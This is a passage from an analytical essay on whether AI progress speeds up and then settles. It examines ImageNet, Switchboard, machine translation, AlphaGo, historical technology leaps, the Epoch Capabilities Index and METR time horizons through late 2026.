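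One better method should therefore produce a jump, but a stream of them can produce a trend because regular small jumps add up. Researchers treat these improvements as extra compute, so a method that needs half as much compute for the same result counts as doubling the compute. Epoch AI estimates that each year's models need about a sixth of the training compute that the previous year's needed to reach a given ability. If compute also grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow eighteenfold a year.

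This suggests that progress could continue after compute stopped growing, as long as researchers kept finding better methods. But they need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experiments drive progress in methods and good ideas become harder to find. In this model, faster growth in compute speeds up the discovery of better methods until the growing difficulty of finding them stops the acceleration. In the long run, methods and the time horizon both improve at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

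They checked part of this model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same training methods but differ in size. Time horizon rose with compute along nearly the same slope in both families, though the line flattened slightly at the top. Two families are not much evidence. Using OpenAI's spending projections as input moved the model's projected date for a one-month time horizon, at a 50% success rate, from 2029 to 2033.

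The model leaves out research feedback. It assumes that computing power, rather than human or AI labour, limits the search for better methods. If AI systems could find better methods without a matching increase in experiments, progress could speed up even while compute grew at a constant rate.

Even when error falls steadily as a power law of compute, it eventually approaches a floor. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained image networks of many sizes and found that the largest had higher error than a simple power law predicts. They added a constant to the equation, *E* = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *c* is the error that no amount of compute removes. Mislabelled photographs are one possible cause. Suppose the floor is 5% and compute grows fast enough to halve the remaining error in each period. Total error would go from 40% to 22.5%, 13.8% and 9.4%,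 falling by a smaller fraction each time, so progress would seem to slow even though compute was growing as fast as before.

For language models, researchers often plot loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, after OpenAI had published its own, and loss falls over time in both. But researchers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't include any gains from that stage. Progress on benchmarks could therefore speed up even if loss kept falling steadily.

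### How the scale changes the size of a speedup

AlexNet's lead over earlier systems depends on how one measures it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. A program could suggest five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five were.

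AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares these results on three scales: the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal, which is the number of photographs a program labels per mistake. It divides AlexNet's gain by the previous year's gain, then subtracts the one year between the contests.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | AlexNet's lead |
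|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

The lead is about three, four or six years, depending on the scale. AI Impacts thinks the raw error rate is the least suitable scale, since cutting error from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The power law is a reason to use the logarithm of the error rate, because exponential growth in compute then gives a straight line. But the winners in 2010 and 2011 did not use deep networks, so the same law may not apply to them.

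The figures are also fragile because the earlier trend covers only one year of progress. AlexNet's team submitted another version, trained on extra photographs, with an error of 15.3%. Using that result raises the leads to about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. The best of the other teams in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If the older methods needed two years to cut the error by 2.4 points, AlexNet was nearly eight years ahead even on the raw error rate.

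A change of scale can also turn one pattern into another. Suppose the share of photographs a program gets wrong halves every year, from 32% to 16%, 8% and 4%. The error rate falls by 16 percentage points, then 8, then 4, so progress seems to be slowing. On a logarithmic scale, progress is steady. The number of photographs per mistake rises from about 3 to 6, 12.5 and 25, which looks like compounding growth. Similarly, a time horizon that doubles every seven months is a steady trend on a logarithmic scale and compounding growth in hours. Points on a composite index have no natural size, so the pattern they show also depends on the choice of scale.

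The assumed shape of the old trend can matter even more than the scale. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of Royal Navy warships had been closer to hyperbolic, and the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

AlexNet's 2012 result could have been a jump, the start of a faster trend or the first sign of compounding growth. Which one it was depends on the results of the contests that followed, not on the choice of scale. AI Impacts' usual rule would require another large leap to establish a new trend.

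## What followed the breakthroughs of 2012–2016

The argument that the present speedup will settle depends on the claim that earlier ones usually did. Checking that claim for a field requires knowing the rate of progress before deep learning, the size of the first gain, the rate afterwards, and how the record ends. Image recognition has the most complete record. The records for speech recognition and Go have gaps, and machine translation has very little comparable data over time.

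### Image recognition

The table lists the winners of the ImageNet contest, which ended in 2017. Gains are measured in halvings of the error rate, so a gain of 1 means the error rate fell by half in a year. The last column compares each gain with the gain from 2010 to 2011, the only one on record before AlexNet.

| Year | Winner | Error | Halvings in the year | Years of progress at the 2010–2011 rate |
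|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.65 | 5.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.91 | 7.1 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.41 | 3.2 |

From 2012 to 2017 the error fell by about 33% a year on average, or 0.57 halvings a year. In the year before AlexNet it fell by about 9%. Measured in halvings per year, the later rate was about four and a half times the earlier one. If the error had fallen at the old rate after 2012, the 2017 winner would have mislabelled about 10.5% of the photographs instead of 2.25%.

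The error fell by a larger fraction in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, the year of AlexNet. Measured in halvings, only about a fifth of the decline after 2011 came in 2012. These results rule out a jump in 2012 followed by a return to the old rate.

The old rate is the least reliable number in this comparison, because it covers a single year and the organisers changed some of the categories between contests. But AlexNet's developers also reported results on the original 2010 photographs, where older methods had cut the error from 28.2% to 25.7% by 2011, almost the same change as in the contest. If the old trend is measured up to the best rival entry of 2012, at 26.2%, the old rate falls to only about 0.05 halvings a year, and the later rate was about eleven times as high.

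More entrants, more compute and better methods kept the pace up. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and most of them used deep networks. The 2014 contest attracted 36. Training compute for the largest systems was growing about tenfold a year, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, halving about every 16 months. Their measure begins with AlexNet, so it doesn't show how quickly older methods had been improving.

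Progress slowed to 0.33 halvings a year in the last two contests, still more than twice the old rate. By then the programs made fewer errors than a trained person, who had mislabelled about 5% of a sample of the photographs. In the final contest, 29 of the 38 teams got more than 95% right.

### Speech recognition

Researchers tested speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The word error rate is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

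In 2011 Microsoft researchers trained a deep network on 309 hours of these recordings and got an error rate of 16.1%. An older type of system trained on the same recordings had an error rate of 23.6%, so the deep network made about a third fewer errors. However, an older system trained on about 2,000 hours of data had already reached 17.1%, and the deep network made only about 6% fewer errors than that system.

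| Year | Low published error | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.1% (Microsoft) | |
| 2014 | 10.4% (IBM) | 14% |
| 2015 | 8.0% (IBM) | 23% |
| 2016 | 5.9% (Microsoft) | 26% |
| 2017 | 5.1% (Microsoft) | 14% |

Over the six years, the error fell by about 17% a year. The earlier rate is harder to calculate, because researchers in the 2000s trained on different recordings and often used different tests, but it must have been much lower. If it had also been 17% a year, the error ten years before systems reached 17.1% would have been above 100%. Good systems around 2000 got roughly a quarter of the words wrong, and a fall from 25% to 17.1% over eleven years is only about 3% a year.

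Speech recognition therefore looks more like a case of faster progress than of a sudden jump. The first deep network was barely ahead of the best-trained older systems, but progress afterwards was several times as fast. The record ends near human performance, which Microsoft measured as a 5.9% error rate for professional transcribers on this test and IBM later measured as 5.1%. With so little room left for improvement, the slower progress in 2017 is only weak evidence that speech research itself was slowing.

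### Machine translation

Google launched its translation service in 2006 with a statistical system that translated short phrases and fitted them together. In 2016 it began replacing that system with a neural network. Barak Turovsky, who managed the product, said the change had improved translations more than the previous ten years of work combined.

Google's researchers asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the neural network 5.43 and human translators 5.50. The network closed 87% of the gap between the old system and the humans, the largest share among six language directions, and the smallest was 58%. The raters saw isolated sentences, which are easier to translate than whole documents because nothing has to stay consistent from one sentence to the next.

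This first gain was large, but Google published no yearly scores for the old system. Turovsky's comparison is the main evidence of how fast that system had been improving, and he was promoting the new product when he made it.

Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-German test, the best phrase-based system scored 20.7 in 2014, and a single copy of Google's neural network scored 24.6 in September 2016. The transformer scored 28.4 nine months later. The second gain was about as large as the first but took less time.

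Researchers had also seen neural translation improve for two years before Google's launch. In 2014 a neural network from Google scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test, below the 37.0 of the best phrase-based system. The change seemed more sudden to users because Google switched them to the new system only after it had overtaken the old one.

The data are too limited to establish a pattern. They show no return to the old rate by 2017, but the old rate is mostly unknown and the new one was measured over less than a year.

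### Go

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and faster hardware accounted for around half of the gain, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*. A stone is a free move that the stronger player gives the weaker one at the start of a game, and is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that progress in such fields was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

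AlphaGo's developers tested it in 2015 against the strongest commercial and open-source Go programs. Silver (2016) reports that a version running on one machine won 494 of 495 games. The team then gave its opponents four free moves, and AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program.

These results give a rough estimate of the gap in years. In Silver's conversion, one amateur rank equals about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. AlphaGo was therefore about five ranks above Crazy Stone, four for the free moves and nearly one for winning 77% of the games despite them. A larger version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which adds almost another rank. At one rank, or stone, a year, the larger version was about six years ahead.

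The newest rival programs were closer to AlphaGo in strength. Facebook's program used a neural network from the start, and it gained two or three ranks within a few months when its developers added a search through possible moves. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked even higher, and its improvement reportedly came from adding neural networks. Deep learning was already speeding up computer Go before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

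DeepMind later published ratings for successive versions:

| Program | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. AlphaGo's ratings rose by about 2,040 points in two years, or 1,020 a year. The old rate of one stone a year was about 230 points, so progress after AlphaGo's first win was more than four times as fast.

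Ratings based on games between versions of the same program can exaggerate improvement, because a new version may exploit weaknesses in the old one that other opponents wouldn't. Even if the true gain was half as large, progress was still about twice as fast as before. Head-to-head results agree with the ratings at the top of the table. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that the October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 points.

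DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, so the ratings cover two years of work at one company. That is long enough to show that progress didn't immediately return to one stone a year, but too short to show what rate it settled at.

### The dispute over AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the standard example in a disagreement about whether trends can predict AI progress. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve rapidly but without sudden leaps. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo's developers had borrowed far more technology than they invented, yet AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength. He argued that people can always find earlier versions of a system's methods in hindsight, but that these don't ensure its abilities improve smoothly.

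His larger point was that if a small technical change can produce a large change in ability, a dangerous AI system could arrive before people have experience with a slightly weaker one.

Christiano replied that very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs. A trend set by small teams says how fast small teams make progress, so a large company that takes up the problem should beat it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had made a similar argument in early 2016. He proposed adjusting AlphaGo's result for three things before calling it a surprise:

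- **Effort.** DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to the project, while rival programs had one or two developers.
- **Hardware.** The largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program.
- **Data.** AlphaGo learned from a large collection of games played online, and Brundage suspected that this gave it an advantage.

Brundage noted that changing the hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to more than 3,000, the difference between playing like an amateur and playing like a professional.

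The hardware AlphaGo used during play explains only part of its lead over older programs. The single-machine version, with eight graphics processors, had already won nearly every game against them, and running it on many machines added only about one rank. Hardware used during play also can't explain the later gains, because AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips and won all 100 games against the Lee Sedol version, which used 48. Training compute and better methods remain possible explanations.

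The two men also disagreed about the size of the leap. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successors were about six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, since someone can search afterwards for a scale that makes any event look predictable. Christiano then switched to Elo ratings and put the strongest version about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five years, a lead of 11 years. After allowing for hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten. He still thought extra effort explained the lead.

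It is less clear that anyone should have predicted the result. The usual forecast was that a computer victory over a professional was at least a decade away, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Some forecasts were much better. Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in 2011 and expected programs to surpass humans in four years. Michael Bowling, who works on game-playing AI, predicted in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. But progress had slowed after Yamashita's forecast, and an update using the same method would probably have given a later date. A forecaster had to know that a rich company was about to take an interest in Go to predict AlphaGo.

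Christiano drew from this the general lesson that leaps happen where few people are working, and become rarer as a field attracts money and starts to resemble an industry. If he is right, a ten-year leap like AlphaGo's is less likely in general-purpose AI, where large companies already compete. Yudkowsky answered that people who like smooth graphs may be choosing to cite the industries that have them.

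Even if Christiano's explanation is correct, progress need not return to its old rate. If progress was slow because teams were small, a lasting increase in effort should speed it up for as long as the effort continues. The old rate would return only if the company lost interest and nobody else took over.

### What followed leaps in other technologies

AI Impacts' survey of technological leaps includes many more cases, though few involve AI. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions from friends, readers and people responding to a cash reward, then looked for historical data on the more promising ones. AI Impacts says they had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty suggestions.

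The team measured every leap the same way it measured AlexNet's lead, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the leap is 95 years. The team counted leaps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large." A researcher also judged whether each leap clearly broke an established trend, and those that did were called "robust."

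AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covered 37 trends, or 38 in some of its tables. It found ten events that produced large, robust leaps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the pyramid of Djoser. Grace counts another five events that produced robust leaps equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and 48 that departed from the best-guess trend when that trend was unclear. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust leap. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain leaps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound on the share for similar technologies.

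Neither of the survey's AI entries, AlexNet and computer chess, counted as a leap. In chess, a result only four years ahead of the trend stood out. The survey did not cover Go. Its AlexNet study stops in 2012, so it measures AlexNet's gain but provides no evidence about what followed.

Some of the other cases do show the rate before and after a breakthrough:

| Measure | Development | Earlier rate | Later rate |
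|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new ceramic, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943, then lasers | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |
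| Book production in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |

Other leaps brought no further progress for a long time. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years. It lost money, so other shipowners had little reason to build a larger one. The new superconductor, by contrast, belonged to a family of materials that other laboratories could immediately explore. Deep learning resembles the superconductor because other teams could copy AlexNet's method and improve it.

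Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a leap. A forecaster who has just seen a leap needs the chance that the rate will change. The 14 out of 15 is instead the chance of finding a leap where the rate changed, so it isn't strong evidence that a leap brings faster progress. The survey's 88 leaps were spread across 20 trends. If only one leap in each of the 14 trends came with a change of rate, the share would be 14 out of 88, or about one in six. Counting trends instead of leaps gives 14 out of 20. The true chance depends on details that these counts leave out.

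The method can also create the link by itself, because it can count a change in the rate of progress as a leap. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next data point comes five years later, that point shows fifty years of progress at the old rate. The method then counts a 45-year leap, even if progress was perfectly smooth at the new rate.

### Which cases people remember and how tests end

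People discuss AlexNet and AlphaGo because their results were dramatic, while years of ordinary benchmark progress get less attention. This selection makes first gains seem larger than they typically are. For example, ImageNet's organisers also ran a contest in which programs had to mark where the main object was in each photograph. In 2012 AlexNet's team cut the winning error from 42.5% to 34.2%, and other teams reached 25.3% by 2014. The improvement after 2012 was equivalent to 0.22 halvings a year, a third of the rate for labelling over the same two years.

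Starting a history at its most famous year can also make progress seem to slow afterward. If yearly gains vary by chance, the year after an exceptional one will usually bring a smaller gain, even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. That didn't happen with AlexNet, since two later years brought larger gains, but it may affect how people remember the period in general.

Saturation is a larger problem. Suppose that 1.5% of the ImageNet photographs have labels so doubtful that no program can match them. Subtracting these leaves the errors that better programs could remove:

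| Period | Halvings a year, all errors | Halvings a year, removable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2015–2017 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Progress slowed by more than half when all errors are counted, but by less than a quarter when only removable errors are counted. The 1.5% is an assumption, but the example shows that a small number of bad labels could account for most of the apparent slowdown.

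A harder version of the same test allows a program only one label for each photograph, and it gives a longer record because scores stay further from the maximum. On the 2010 photographs, older methods cut the error rate from 47.1% to 45.7% in a year, a fall of about 3%. On later photographs, the error rate fell from 38.1% for AlexNet in 2012 to 17.3% for a Google network in 2017, or about 15% a year. It then fell by about 12% a year, to 9.0% for another Google network by 2022.

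The comparison reflects more than better methods, because the later network also learned from billions of additional images. But it covers ten years, and the rate of improvement was nearly the same in both halves. Anyone who looked only at the contest would have thought that progress in image labelling slowed sharply in 2016 and ended in 2017.

### How much of the first premise survives

If "settled" means that progress returned to its old rate, none of the four fields supports the premise. Progress in image recognition did not return to its old rate, and progress in speech almost certainly didn't either. Go stayed well above its old rate for as long as DeepMind published ratings. Translation has no usable earlier rate for comparison.

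If "settled" means that progress became steady at a higher rate, the premise is plausible but has much less support than people usually assume. Its best support is the ten-year record for single-label image recognition. The shorter records are ambiguous. In both the ImageNet contest and Switchboard, progress sped up for several years and slowed only when programs reached about human accuracy. Those results could come from a steady trend with some random variation, or from compounding growth that ended when scores had no room left to improve.

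This leaves one reasonably good case of a higher steady trend, or two if speech also counts. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next speedup won't settle at a new rate is 33% after one settled case and 25% after two, compared with 14% after five. A forecaster who relies on the record of 2012–2016 should therefore expect progress since 2022 to stay above its earlier pace for years, but has only modest evidence that it will stop accelerating.

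## Gains on many benchmarks at once since 2022

The ImageNet and Switchboard records end near human accuracy, when models were making few errors on either test. A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can track progress for longer than a single test can. It gives forecasters comparable scores over several years, on tasks of very different difficulty, which the older record mostly lacks.

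### How a composite index works

A benchmark can compare two models only if both get some answers right and some wrong. Epoch AI points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A benchmark also hides differences between models when they all score near the maximum.

Epoch AI gets around this by giving each model a single number for its ability, much like a chess rating, and placing each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. If *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope, the expected score is

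score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability between those extremes, so Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep slopes to saturate quickly and those with shallow slopes to separate models over a wider range.

Two imaginary benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2. The easier one has a difficulty of 140 and the harder one 155.

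| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Ability rises by 10 points in every row, but the easier benchmark alone would show gains shrinking from 38 percentage points to 10, and the harder one alone would show them growing from 4 to 46.

In practice, researchers work backwards from the scores to the abilities. A score of 27% on the harder benchmark gives ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. Dividing by the slope gives −5, so the model's ability is 155 − 5 = 150. Other benchmarks will give slightly different answers for the same model, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The first version of the method used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use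 release dates, so it doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line.

Real scores vary as widely as those in the example. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, which scores 142 on the index, got 78% on practice problems for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

No single number can describe everything a model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its index score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained about 81% of the variation on average. This is enough to track the overall pace, though critics dispute whether ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

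### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more concrete unit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper on the subject, METR timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

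A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, though people often misread it as how long the model can work. A model with a time horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

The figures below come from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, except the last, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
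|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 0.8 to 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

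The time horizon doubled about every eight months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and slightly faster than every four months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, because METR had few long tasks, often had to guess how long people would need for them, and was close to running out of tasks that the best models failed. But the pace rose even if the true figure is at the low end of the range, 5.3 hours, which would mean a doubling about every five months. The high end, 66 hours, would mean one about every two and a half months.

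Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with a time horizon half that long, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

Estimates of the speedup depend on the years compared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so the 2025 pace was about one and a half times the historical one. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration dating from October 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons went from tripling every year to growing tenfold every year, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

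In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, a steady trend on a logarithmic scale.

### The pace of the index

Epoch AI estimates that the index went from rising 8 points a year to rising 15. To get this estimate, it fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It then repeated the fit on thousands of random resamplings of the data to see how much the results varied.

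| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the change | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the change | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the change | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamplings, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not test whether smooth exponential growth would have fit as well.

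A bend in a trend line is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. When Epoch AI ran a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, the test still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The case for a real acceleration depends largely on whether models released after the bend follow the new trend.

So far they mostly have. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while reasoning models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The split partly reflects release date, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

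When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already at 137.3, while the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of earlier progress, and a faster trend followed it. This jump may also explain why the joined lines bend in April, five months before any reasoning model existed. Lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so they fit it most closely by steepening before it happens.

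Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show the jump in isolation. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, having made R1 by giving the same underlying model more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI scores them at 133 and 140. By its estimates, the extra training increased compute by less than a fifth but improved the score by about as much as a year of the old trend. Google's closest equivalent, the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored only about a point apart, so the gain varied a lot between companies.

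The record rose at about the same measured rate in both parts of the reasoning era. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the rate had been doubling every year, the second period would have been about 80% faster. The scores at either end are uncertain by about 3 points, so there could have been a modest acceleration, but probably not one of that size.

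By mid-2026 the speedup looked rather like single-label image recognition after AlexNet, where the rate of progress jumped and then held steady at the higher level. Premise 1 of the settling argument would lead a forecaster to expect this faster but steady trend.

### The records of autumn 2026

The newest results fit the line less well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending Epoch AI's September line to that date gives about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend.

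Fable 5.2's score makes a large difference to the trend. With it as the endpoint, the index has risen by 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 15 points a year before that, which would be an acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but only one data point. No model beat Fable 5's record between June and mid-August, so some of the autumn's gain made up for a slow summer. Epoch AI also changed its scoring in the same month, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, though the change moved strong models by only about a point on average.

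The September line gives a range of 166 to 176 for a record set on 1 January 2027. One score above that range could be a fluke, but several in a row would mean that the straight line no longer fits the scores.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, nostalgebraist observed that the 2024 speedup occurred in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled.

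Epoch AI's scores support the claim about Anthropic. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then to Fable 5 it rose by about 22 points a year, or 24 if Fable 5.2 is included. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a similar finding from Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI. METR suspects that AI's help with research caused much of the change, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

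If each company sped up once and then kept a constant pace, the industry record can still bend upward twice, because the record is always the leading company's score. Suppose one company gains 15 points a year and another starts 10 points behind but gains 22. The record rises by 15 points a year until the second company catches up, after about 17 months, and by 22 a year from then on. A forecaster who looked only at the record might mistake this change for the start of compounding growth, even though both companies were improving at a constant rate.

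### How much of AI has sped up

All these figures come from tests that people can score reliably, so they don't show how general the speedup is. Epoch AI examined this in an April 2026 study using four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

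Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. A complicated curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test. They also removed observations one at a time to see whether a different curve would perform best.

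Progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure, but not on WeirdML V2, where one straight line predicted the results best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

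WeirdML problems involve programming, and a computer can check the answers, so the speedup seems likely to appear there. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, its absence would mean that models improved fastest at the kind of work companies trained them for, and that less of the improvement carried over to similar tasks than a single ability score implies.

The three measures that did speed up also overlap. FrontierMath and the school competition problems count towards both the general index and the mathematics index. Epoch AI found that the general index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. In the fitted relationship, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 index points. A rise of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every four months, and a rise of 6 points to one about every nine months. METR's data gave nearly the same doubling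 times, so the general index and time horizons largely reflect the same change.

The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be narrower than it appears from the headline numbers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on tasks like writing a research plan, because the plan's quality may take months to become clear.

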